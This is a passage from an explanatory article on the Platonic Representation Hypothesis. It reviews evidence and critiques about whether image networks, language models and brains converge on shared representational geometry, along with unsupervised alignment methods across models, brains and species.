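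The second experiment compared image networks, which received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received the pictures' captions. For every pair of layers, Huh and colleagues scored how closely each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption, and they reported the highest score. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and the image networks had been trained in five ways.

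Agreement scores between language models and image networks rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted text. Better image networks also agreed more with language models. OpenAI's CLIP scored highest, as one would expect, since it was trained to match pictures with captions.

The highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023), or 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) helps to answer this with baselines from the same Wikipedia data. CLIP's own image and text embeddings score 0.20, two image networks reach 0.54, and two language models reach about 0.5. So 0.16 is not far below the score from explicit training on image-text pairs, but it is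 well below the agreement between two networks that process the same kind of data.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among networks of one kind. They set it aside as too strict, since the exact dissimilarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That choice is reasonable, but the neighbour score considers only which items are closest to each other and ignores the rest of the geometry, so the evidence is narrower than the hypothesis.

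### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. Each task a network must solve rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a network that solves many tasks. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best solution and to find it in training. Finally, training favours simple fits, even though a very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with size.

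These pressures restrict what a network computes more clearly than they restrict its geometry, since a later layer can undo the stretching of an embedding. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a result of this kind for linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. The training procedure selects one of the many maps that the output layer can undo, so whether distances agree between training runs depends on that procedure. Networks might therefore need similar training methods, as well as similar tasks, to learn the same geometry.

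Huh and colleagues also mention that models may be converging partly because researchers tend to build systems that imitate people and run well on the available chips. They exempt special-purpose systems from their hypothesis, since a network that only keeps a car in its lane may do better with shortcuts than with a model of reality.

### How co-occurrence could fix the endpoint

The paper's mathematical argument concerns an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera and a writer each record every event. A learner then receives pairs of observations of one kind, either two pictures or two words, and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or were drawn at random. Learners of this type are called contrastive. The best possible one has embeddings *f* whose dot products satisfy

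f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

The pointwise mutual information of *a* and *b* is log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. In an invented example, cats, dogs and trucks each make up 1 per cent of observations, so any two of them would form 0.01 per cent of nearby pairs if they occurred independently. Cat and dog form 0.1 per cent, so their value is log 10, or 2.3. Cat and truck form only 0.005 per cent, so theirs is log 0.5, or −0.7.

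Each cat event produces exactly one cat picture and one word "cat". The probabilities are therefore the same for pictures as for words, so a learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on words arrive at the same dot products without sharing data.

The proof assumes that events are discrete, that the world is smooth enough for such an embedding to exist, and that the learner has enough data and finds the optimum. Its least realistic assumption is that events and observations correspond one to one. A writer may use "cat" for both a black cat and a white one, which leaves the language model with one vector where the image network has two. More training cannot restore a distinction that the captions omit. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that agreement will rise only up to a cap set by the information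 the two signals share and by the capacity of the models. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did increase agreement.

In a test of the argument on colours, co-occurrence in small photographs and in text each gave roughly the layout that people perceive. This is encouraging, but colour is a favourable case because colour words describe something that pixels record directly.

The argument also predicts more than shared neighbours. If two systems have the same dot products up to a constant, centring removes the constant and their CKA is exactly 1. The strict measure that Huh and colleagues set aside is therefore the one closest to their theory. (*Reality and Practice*, a philosophical response, accepts the convergence but denies that a co-occurrence statistic supports the Platonic framing.)

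### Correcting for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines how much of the trend came from size alone. CKA is biased towards high scores for wide networks, which matters here because the Wikipedia comparison had between 0.19 and 8 units per item. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this bias because its chance level does not depend on width.

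Depth separately inflates scores. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 form 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Stronger language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects push raw scores in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

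Their correction is a permutation test that also rescales the score:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, *s*.
2. Shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Combine the real and shuffled scores, and take as the threshold *τ* the value that only about 5 per cent of them exceed.
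4. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*.

Suppose a CKA of 0.50 has a threshold of 0.40, and a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 has a threshold of 0.02. Calibration would cut the CKA to 0.17 but the neighbour score only to 0.14. Shuffling only after choosing the best layers would not be enough, because that choice itself inflates the score.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, following the original protocol. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for the mutual nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of video networks with language models showed the same pattern, although the neighbour score rose clearly only for the larger video networks.

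Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations. Even among close neighbours, the models matched on which items were near but not on how near they were. They say their version "refines rather than refutes" Huh and colleagues' original hypothesis, since matching geometries would imply matching neighbourhoods but not the reverse. Their result also supports Huh and colleagues on the measure that the original paper relied on most.

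A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not obviously zero, so "largely disappears" describes the global trend better than "disappears". Calibration also removes only the similarity that remains after shuffling, and it doesn't show whether the rest comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their design and from the text they process. Shuffling the items would destroy much of that similarity, so calibration would not remove it. This problem matters less when one network receives pixels and the other receives words, because the two inputs have little superficial similarity.

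### Enlarging the set of items

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) instead questioned the use of only 1,024 items. In such a small collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. If 11 of the pictures show cars, an image network and a language model that both recognise cars will give each car the other ten as neighbours, for a perfect score on those items. A collection a thousand times larger would have about 11,000 cars, making the test finer. The image network's ten nearest neighbours might then be the cars in the most similar pose, and the language model's might be cars of the same make, with almost no overlap even though neither model had changed.

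They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With DINOv2, an image network that learns without captions, and OpenLLaMA, they obtained these scores:

| Items to choose from | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which here is less than one in a million. But identical embeddings would agree at every scale, and these two share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. When *k* grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1 per cent, the score stayed stable.

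A finer test might be harder for any two networks, so comparisons within one kind of data serve as a check. Pairs of language models and pairs of image networks kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. Their scores at most halved between 1,024 and a million items, while the score between pictures and text at *k* = 1 fell about fiftyfold. Some of these pairs were two sizes of the same model, which makes agreement easier. But the score between DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, which were trained by different methods, also fell much less than the scores of pairs that compared pictures with text.

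Koepke and colleagues also checked other explanations for the decline. It persisted when they chose new layers for each collection size, when they used stronger models, and when they replaced a million Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, though the descriptions raised the scores overall.

They then tested the trend with model strength on 55 language models by fitting a line to the models from the original study and using it to predict the scores of stronger ones. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the line did worse than predicting the newer models' average score, because the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. The line had some predictive value on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, with an R² of 0.30 and 0.49. With a million items, the trend vanished at *k* = 10 but returned when *k* covered 1 per cent of them.

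Koepke and colleagues' last test dropped the one-to-one pairing. They used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each real caption, and added the generated items step by step to one side only. Agreement fell, even though they counted any caption of the right picture as a match. A picture's nearest neighbour was now often another picture of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour described something else. They treat this as a weakness of the score, which falls both when representations disagree and when the numbers of items are uneven. The test is therefore weaker evidence against convergence than the enlarged collections are, but it does show how much the original result depended on one-to-one pairs.

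### Local agreement or coarse agreement

Gröger and colleagues describe the agreement that survives calibration as local because it concerns each item's ten nearest neighbours, but Koepke and colleagues call it coarse because ten items out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the collection. The same share of 15 million pictures would be 150,000, closer to a broad category than to a neighbourhood. On this reading, calibration didn't separate local from global similarity, since both measures reflected the same broad categories.

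The results from the enlarged collections fit the second description better. If models shared local structure, they should agree about equally well on very close neighbours, but they do not. This does not undermine the calibration, which addresses whether scores rise with size for the wrong reasons.

The two groups also seem to disagree about global similarity, though they measured different things. Gröger and colleagues tested whether it rises with model strength, while Koepke and colleagues measured how high it is. Koepke's group used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 500-word captions. After calibration, CKA between image and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of its level between image networks, while RSA reached 51 to 58 per cent. Three high-variance directions accounted for 80 per cent of CKA's weight. The RSA score was 0.75 with those three alone and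 fell to 0.55 as the rest were included. The remaining directions weren't noise, because they were consistent across models of the same kind.

Image and language models seem to share a few broad distinctions and arrange much of the rest differently. But the data don't quite fit a simple division between shared categories and unshared detail. Within a single ImageNet class, RSA reached 77 to 85 per cent of its level between image networks, about the same as for the averages of whole classes. Koepke and colleagues describe the result as overlapping *Umwelten*, biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual worlds of different animals.

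*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a third description. The nearest-neighbour score records only which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. Comparing the two therefore confuses the scale of agreement, local or global, with the kind of agreement. The paper instead compares minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The share of links that two trees have in common is a global measure that ignores the lengths of the links. After calibration, this measure rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, and the two correlated at 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

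They then gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed about its length. When a 10 per cent mismatch removed about 60 per cent of the credit, the neighbour score kept 39 per cent of its value and the tree score kept 35 per cent. The trend with model size also weakened. This is good evidence that models agree better about relations than about distances. The evidence for global agreement is less convincing, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 items, these links make up at least half of the tree, so the two scores were bound to be related.

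### Replies and a later retest

Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, defended its approach in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), which appeared before either critique. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he said, arguing that differences between models explain less than their similarities do. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* who had advised three of the four original authors, replied that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained similar information by design. Isola's point is a good reason to look for common structure, but it does not help determine how much exists.

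The proposed cap on agreement is a stronger defence, since it predicts that poor captions will hide a trend. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer image network, on several sets of captions. On short or noisy captions, agreement correlated weakly to moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge (0.26 and 0.46). On long, careful captions by human writers, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the captions to a tenth of their length. How clean and informative the captions are therefore seems to matter more than how long they are. Agreement also rose with scores on a science test, but not with scores on mathematics problems, which depend less on knowledge that pictures could also contain.

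This weakens the claim that the trend has stopped for newer models, but it does not answer the objection about scale, because Herbst and colleagues again looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Missing information may also not fully explain why the cap is so low. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions stopped improving agreement at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between models of the same kind. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) suggests a reason. It models data as a hierarchy whose abstract upper levels are shared across languages and modalities, while the lower levels, such as vocabulary, are specific to each.

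### Shared features

Scores that compare whole representation spaces cannot show which features two models share. Researchers often look for shared features with a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, with a separate map into and out of it for each model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as dictionaries trained for each model alone, and most of its features were active in all four models.

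The result is striking, but the training explicitly rewarded features that could reconstruct one model's activity from another's. It shows that a common dictionary is possible for these four models, which is all that Ognev and colleagues claim. Dictionaries trained separately match only in part, even when they describe the same data. This is not necessarily evidence against convergence, because a poor match between features may reflect differences between the dictionaries more than between the models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that different dictionaries can divide up the same curved surface of concepts in different ways while preserving its geometry.

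Another approach compares directions in the embedding by their effect on a model's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the vector that most increases a language model's tendency to produce each word, and the vector that most increases an image classifier's tendency to choose each class. After a single rotation, the vectors from vision models approximately matched those from language models. The researchers also took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both pictures and text. The model then named a different object in that region. This is causal evidence, which similarity scores cannot provide. The geometric agreement is also greater than the Aristotelian version would suggest, although it concerns words and classes, where even the critics find that models agree. The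 receiving model had also learned from text, which made the transfer easier than it would be with a pure image network.

### What the hypothesis says about brains

Huh and colleagues briefly extend their argument to brains. They reason that brains and networks should arrive at similar solutions because both face the problem of finding the structure in images, text and sounds. As evidence, they cite earlier studies of networks that predict neural responses or human judgements of similarity, but they add no new brain data. They also note that engineers train networks on tasks that human vision evolved to perform, such as recognising objects. Training on these tasks could make networks match the human brain without any general convergence on reality.

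*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws testable predictions from the idea. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, then models should match brain data better when they are larger, are trained on more tasks, or combine pictures with text.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tests the link between the two kinds of agreement more directly by separating the dimensions that recur across many image networks from those specific to one. The recurring dimensions better predicted neural activity in macaque IT and human similarity judgements, even after controlling for object category. However, the model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to each network's geometry, so a large part of what these networks represent is not shared. The model-specific dimensions also mostly described lower-level visual properties, whereas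 IT responds to whole objects, so the choice of brain area may explain some of the recurring dimensions' advantage. An earlier visual area might favour the model-specific dimensions instead.

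## Translating between spaces without matched examples

All the scores described so far require the researcher to specify which items correspond, such as which caption belongs to which picture. A harder test leaves out this pairing. If two spaces have the same shape, and that shape is irregular enough, the distances within each space are sufficient to match their points.

In the first toy example, the distances are 1.4 between cat and dog, 7.1 between cat and truck, and 8.0 between dog and truck in the first network. The corresponding distances in the animal are 4.2, 21.2 and 24.0. If the animal's points had no labels, we could still identify them from these distances. The two closest points must be cat and dog, so the third is truck, and cat is whichever of the other two is nearer to truck. This method would not work for systems A and B, despite their perfect RSA score, because a rectangle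 is symmetrical and four different pairings fit its distances equally well.

*Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations* (Takeda, Abe and colleagues, 2025) describes other differences that a high RSA score can hide. Two brains' representations might match only by category, so that an apple in one corresponds to any fruit in the other. In a ring-shaped space, every item in one brain might correspond to its neighbour in the other. RSA cannot detect either case, because it tests only the pairing that the researcher supplies. A failure to match without labels is harder to interpret, because symmetry or a poor search can cause it, as can a real difference.

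### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Trying every pairing is impossible for more than a few items. A set of 118 pictures has more than 10¹⁹⁴ pairings. Gromov-Wasserstein matching instead searches for a good "transport plan", a table Γ in which the entry Γᵢₖ is the share of item *i* in one space that goes to item *k* in the other. The search minimises

cost = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where D and D′ are the distances within the two spaces. In plain terms, if *i* corresponds to *k* and *j* to *l*, then *i* and *j* should be as far apart as *k* and *l*.

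In the toy example, with distances rescaled so that the longest is 1, the squared differences over the three pairs of items add up to 0 for the correct pairing. Swapping cat and truck raises the sum to 1.36, but swapping cat and dog raises it to only 0.03. A little noise could therefore make the method confuse similar items, but it would take much more noise to confuse very different ones.

The search can also stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Researchers usually add a term that favours spread-out plans, and vary its weight. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* tried 500 weights and kept the plan with the lowest objective value. Researchers can then use the pairs from a plan to fit a rotation. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023)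 did this to align the way people and language models arrange 93 colours.

Takeda and colleagues tested the method on recordings from mice that saw 118 natural scenes. They divided the mice into two groups, pooled each group's data into a "pseudo-mouse", and used the method to match the scenes between the two. Averaged over ten such divisions, accuracy ranged from 47 to 100 per cent across the six areas of visual cortex, compared with 0.85 per cent by chance. In the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye, accuracy was only 2.8 per cent, even though the two dissimilarity matrices correlated at about 0.4. The method can therefore fail to match almost all the scenes even when the RSA score is moderate.

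The primary visual cortex matched itself across pseudo-mice, which pool data from different animals, 94 per cent of the time. It matched other areas at close to chance, whereas some pairs of higher visual areas matched each other more than 50 per cent of the time. In humans, brain scans of the same visual areas also aligned well between people. Pooling averages out differences between animals, so the mouse result is weaker evidence about individuals than it may seem.

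### Translating text embeddings

Takeda and colleagues hid the labels, but both groups of mice had seen the same scenes. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used inputs that did not overlap. It proposes a "strong" Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge so closely that a translation between their embeddings can be learned without matched pairs.

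Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, uses small neural networks to carry vectors from each text model into a shared space and out again. Other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translators train until the two are hard to tell apart. A translated vector could still look genuine but have the wrong meaning, so the training also penalises vectors that change when translated to another space and back, and translations that distort the relations between vectors. When the researchers removed any one of several parts of this procedure, performance fell to around chance.

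Vec2vec was trained on a million short passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. The test translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors from the other model represented the same passage. Three of the five main models are built on BERT, and their vectors nearly always matched each other's without translation. For the other pairs, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while vec2vec put the correct passage first 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Gromov-Wasserstein and similar methods scored about zero on these pairs, even when given embeddings of the same texts from both models.

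The translations also preserved some content. For some pairs of models, software that reconstructs text from embeddings revealed information about up to 80 per cent of a sample of company emails, as judged by a language model. This makes a leaked database a privacy risk even when the attacker doesn't know which model produced the embeddings.

Performance was much worse outside the training material. A translator trained on search queries and Wikipedia answers still worked on most tweets, but on medical records it put the correct text first only 1 to 60 per cent of the time for models with different underlying networks. Accuracy when translating to or from CLIP, which had also learned from images, ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 1 per cent with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 92 per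 cent with a million.

Training was also unstable. In a test with unrelated models, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80 per cent accuracy within the time allowed. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, but someone with no matched pairs would need another way to recognise a good run.

### A simpler method

A neural network can bend and stretch a space, so the success of vec2vec does not by itself show that two spaces have the same shape. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the networks with a map that is close to a rotation. The procedure is as follows:

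1. Centre both sets of vectors, scale each vector to length 1, and divide each set into 20 clusters.
2. Compute the similarities among the cluster centres in each space, and find the pairing of centres that makes the two tables agree best.
3. Describe every sentence by its similarity to each of the paired centres. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times and join the descriptions, so that a few bad pairings do little harm.
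4. For each sentence in the first space, find the 50 sentences in the second with the most similar descriptions. The average of their vectors is its provisional partner.
5. Solve for the rotation that brings the sentences closest to their provisional partners, which is a Procrustes alignment.
6. Apply the rotation, find new partners among the nearest vectors in the second space, solve again and blend the new rotation with the old one. Repeat this 50 to 100 times, then make one final correction using 500 clusters.

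The two sets have no sentence in common, so no sentence has an exact partner. Dar expected them to share recurring themes, which the clusters capture. Pairing the cluster centres is much like Gromov-Wasserstein matching but involves 20 points instead of thousands, which Dar thinks is one reason it succeeds. The first pairs can be rough as long as they are right on average, because each improvement in the rotation produces better pairs, which are then used to improve the rotation further.

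Using 60,000 sentences, 8,192 of them reserved for testing, the method ranked the correct sentence first 96 to 100 per cent of the time across all 20 translation directions between the five models. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics chip. One pair of models required 30 clusters, and even then the method occasionally reached only about 90 per cent in a run.

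This is better evidence for a shared shape than vec2vec provides, though the shapes are similar rather than identical. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target was only 0.49 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. (Dar removes the mean vector first, which lowers the figure.) Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in such spaces, so a translation can be quite inaccurate and still be closer to its target than to any of thousands of alternatives. The method doesn't need matched sentences, but it does need the two sets of sentences to cover similar subject matter. Here both sets were random samples from one collection, so the same themes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

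### From one brain to another

Neuroscientists usually align different people's brain responses by using shared stimuli. In hyperalignment, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011, several people see the same pictures or film, and the researcher uses their responses to each picture or moment as matched pairs. A Procrustes rotation then aligns one person's voxel space with another's. This corrects for differences in where each brain encodes a feature, but it requires shared stimuli. Nakamura, Kaji and colleagues (2024) dropped that requirement in *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* by assuming that the relations among responses are partly the same in everyone. They tested the method on a network model of the visual cortex and on human brain data.

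Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla ran a more demanding test in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (May 2026). They used fMRI scans of eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, each of whom viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. They trained only on photographs that just one of the eight had seen. The final test used 515 photographs that all eight had seen.

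A separate encoder for each person turns the activity of about 85,000 voxels into 128 numbers. It first gives more weight to voxels that respond consistently to repeats of a picture, then keeps the 768 directions with the most variance. A version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds combinations of these directions that agree across repeats. Finally, a small neural network moves responses to the same picture closer together and responses to different pictures further apart. The encoder uses no image model and no data from other people.

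They then applied Dar's method to every pair of people. Since the result depends on the random start, they ran it ten times for each direction and chose among the runs by consistency. Rotating from one person to a second and then to a third should give the same result as rotating directly from the first to the third. This check let them recognise a good run without matched pairs. The table shows the results for the 515 test photographs, averaged over all pairs of people.

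| Data | Alignment | Correct picture ranked first | Average rank of correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan data without the encoder | none | 0.7% | 189 |
| Scan data without the encoder | Gromov-Wasserstein | 1.1% | 166 |
| Learned embeddings | Gromov-Wasserstein | 46.5% | 81 |
| Learned embeddings | unpaired rotation | 78.0% | 2.7 |
| Learned embeddings | rotation from paired pictures | 88.2% | 1.7 |
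| Chance | | 0.2% | 258 |

The unpaired rotation came within about ten percentage points of the accuracy of a rotation fitted to as many as 485 matched pictures. Combining the pairwise rotations into a single space for all eight people raised accuracy to 82 per cent, even though nothing in the training indicated which responses in different brains were to similar pictures.

### What the encoder contributes

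The encoder is essential to this result. With Gromov-Wasserstein matching in both cases, accuracy was 1.1 per cent without the encoder and 46.5 per cent with it. (Marcos-Manchón and colleagues do not report the unpaired rotation on data without the encoder, so the comparison covers only one of the two matching methods.)

Much of the improvement probably comes from removing noise, since two people's responses to a picture can hardly match if one person's responses to it don't reliably match each other. Reducing the scan data to its main directions, without the rest of the encoder, made it possible to match one person's response to a picture with the same person's response to a repeat only 19 per cent of the time. With the full encoder, the figure was 82 per cent.

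The encoders could not have supplied the correspondences, because each learned from one person's responses to a different set of pictures. But they may have made the spaces more similar in shape. CCA usually gives every direction it finds the same variance, which would make systems A and C identical. Like A and C, two people's brains could represent the same features with different strengths. Their geometries would then differ in the cortex but match after encoding. The last stage, which separates different pictures in the same way for everyone, could have a similar effect.

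Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the contribution of the shared encoder design from that of the brains. Training encoders of different designs for different people would be a useful control. The researchers add that finding the right picture is not enough to show that distances are equal, which would need a direct test. In the two people with the most reliable responses, a repeat identified the right picture at least 98 per cent of the time, but the dissimilarity matrices of the repeats correlated at only about 0.6.

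One of their experiments partly addresses this concern by testing the alignment against measured voxel responses. They trained a regression to predict a person's voxel responses from that person's embeddings, then gave it another person's aligned embeddings. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.35 on average, compared with 0.43 when the embeddings came from the same person. The alignment therefore carries information about brain activity as well as the learned space.

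The eight participants were all human, took part in the same experiment and saw photographs from the same collection. Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Brains, One Geometry* that comparing separate experiments is harder because scanners, tasks and pictures also differ. They combine eight datasets by training one model to map brain activity into CLIP's image space. This makes the data comparable, but some of the common geometry may then come from CLIP. Takeda and colleagues studied both mice and humans but matched mice only with mice and humans only with humans. Because people share so much of their biology and experience, a match between them is weak evidence that a macaque or a mouse would have the same geometry.

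### Could the same approach translate animal communication?

Researchers have translated between human languages with few or no matched sentences, often by rotating one language's embeddings onto another's. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when this kind of translation could work for an animal such as the sperm whale. Several of them belong to Project CETI, which aims to decipher sperm whale communication.

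An accurate translation of whale calls would not have the same distribution as English text, because whales do not discuss things like smartphones. The theory therefore uses a language model to estimate how plausible each translation is, and selects the translator whose output is most plausible overall. This does not require the two languages to have the same overall shape. Suppose a translator wrongly gives "ocean basin" for "reef". One sentence might still make sense, but later sentences about sea turtles would be implausible, because sea turtles do not live at the bottom of the ocean. Over enough text, a consistently wrong translator should produce more and more nonsense.

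This approach depends on strong assumptions. The set of candidate translators must include a correct one and be small relative to the complexity of the language. The recordings must already be in text form, and the language model must not rule out true translations.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove error bounds for two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states a relation between two concepts, such as "sharks eat salmon". The animal's language has *r* concepts and the human language has *n*. Each concept has *d* links to others on average, *α* measures how far the two languages agree about the links, and *m* is the number of recorded sentences. With high probability, the share of wrong translations is at most a constant times

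log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

More recordings shrink only the second term. The first term depends on how many links each concept has to others and how much the two languages agree. If agreement halves, each concept needs four times as many links to compensate. A complex language is therefore easier to translate than a simple one, because it has fewer interchangeable parts. For the same reason, an irregular triangle is easier to match than a rectangle.

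The other model assumes no grammar, only that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in both languages. The error falls as the number of recordings grows, up to a limit set by the size of the animal's language. In both models, the data needed grows in much the same way as it would with matched translations.

These results do not show how many whale recordings would be enough. For 1,000 animal concepts and 10,000 human ones, with links between a tenth of all pairs and an agreement of one half, the full version of the first bound is about 29. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case, though the true error could be far lower. The theory also does not establish whether a computer could find the best translator in a reasonable time.

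Goldwasser and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic languages, the first kind of which had at most ten concepts. A later paper, *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), concerns codes that artificial agents develop among themselves, so neither paper covers real animal communication. Even with real recordings, success would be hard to confirm. Fluent and consistent translations would be encouraging, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. When two people are shown photographs, researchers can check a translation against the photographs, but for whale calls they would need independent evidence, such as what the animals were doing at the time.

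## The same pictures shown to humans and macaques

Macaques can look at the same photographs as people, which gives researchers the matched items they lack for whale calls. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, were the first to compare how populations of neurons in the two species respond to the same set of objects. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the geometry of these responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

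### The 2008 experiment

The stimuli were 92 colour photographs of single objects on a grey background. They included human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The monkey data came from an earlier study in which two macaques saw more than 1,000 pictures for about a tenth of a second each, with no pause between them. Electrodes recorded 674 neurons, one at a time, and each neuron's response was its average firing rate over 140 milliseconds. Four people saw the pictures in an fMRI scanner for 0.3 seconds each, at least four seconds apart, while reporting the colour of a small cross. In each person, the researchers used the 316 IT voxels that had responded most strongly to objects in separate scans.

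For each of the 4,186 possible pairs of the 92 pictures, the researchers calculated 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two response patterns across neurons or voxels. They averaged the four people's results and pooled the two monkeys' neurons, which gave one dissimilarity matrix per species.

The two matrices correlated at 0.49, so each accounts for about 24 per cent of the variance in the other. Noise in both sets of recordings must explain some of the rest. To test whether the match was due to chance, Kriegeskorte and colleagues shuffled the picture labels of one matrix 10,000 times, and none of the shuffles gave so high a correlation. However, shuffling also mixes up categories such as faces and tools, so any two systems that separate the same few categories would probably pass this test, and tests within a category are more demanding.

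The differences in recording method make the match more surprising. The monkey data are spikes from single cells, whereas each human voxel pools many thousands of neurons. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* (2024) points out that fMRI supports strong conclusions about neurons' selectivity only with extra assumptions. The timing and tasks also differed. These differences would normally lower the correlation between the species, so they are unlikely to explain it. They do make a failure to match harder to interpret. Pooling the monkeys' neurons adds to this difficulty because it leaves no measure of how much one monkey differs from another.

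### Where the match holds

The correlation between the species varied greatly with the pictures:

| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of humans (faces or bodies) | 0.66 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |
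| Both human bodies | 0.53 |
| Both animal bodies | 0.12 (not significant) |

The division between animate and inanimate things cannot fully explain the agreement between the species, because they also agreed when only animate or only inanimate things were compared. They agreed weakly even on pairs of one animate and one inanimate thing.

But much of the agreement within categories may come from differences between their subcategories. The correlation was 0.31 for all faces together but undetectable for human faces or animal faces alone, so the match could come mostly from the difference between human and animal faces. Among bodies, only the human ones matched. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest this could be because they included separate body parts as well as whole bodies, while the animal bodies were all whole and mostly four-limbed. As with image networks and language models, the evidence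 for agreement is stronger for broad distinctions than for fine ones.

Finding no match within human faces or within animal faces is weak evidence of a real difference, because each group had only 12 pictures, or 66 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a measured correlation of 0.12 would be compatible with a true value of about 0.35, and a measured −0.05 with a true value of about 0.19.

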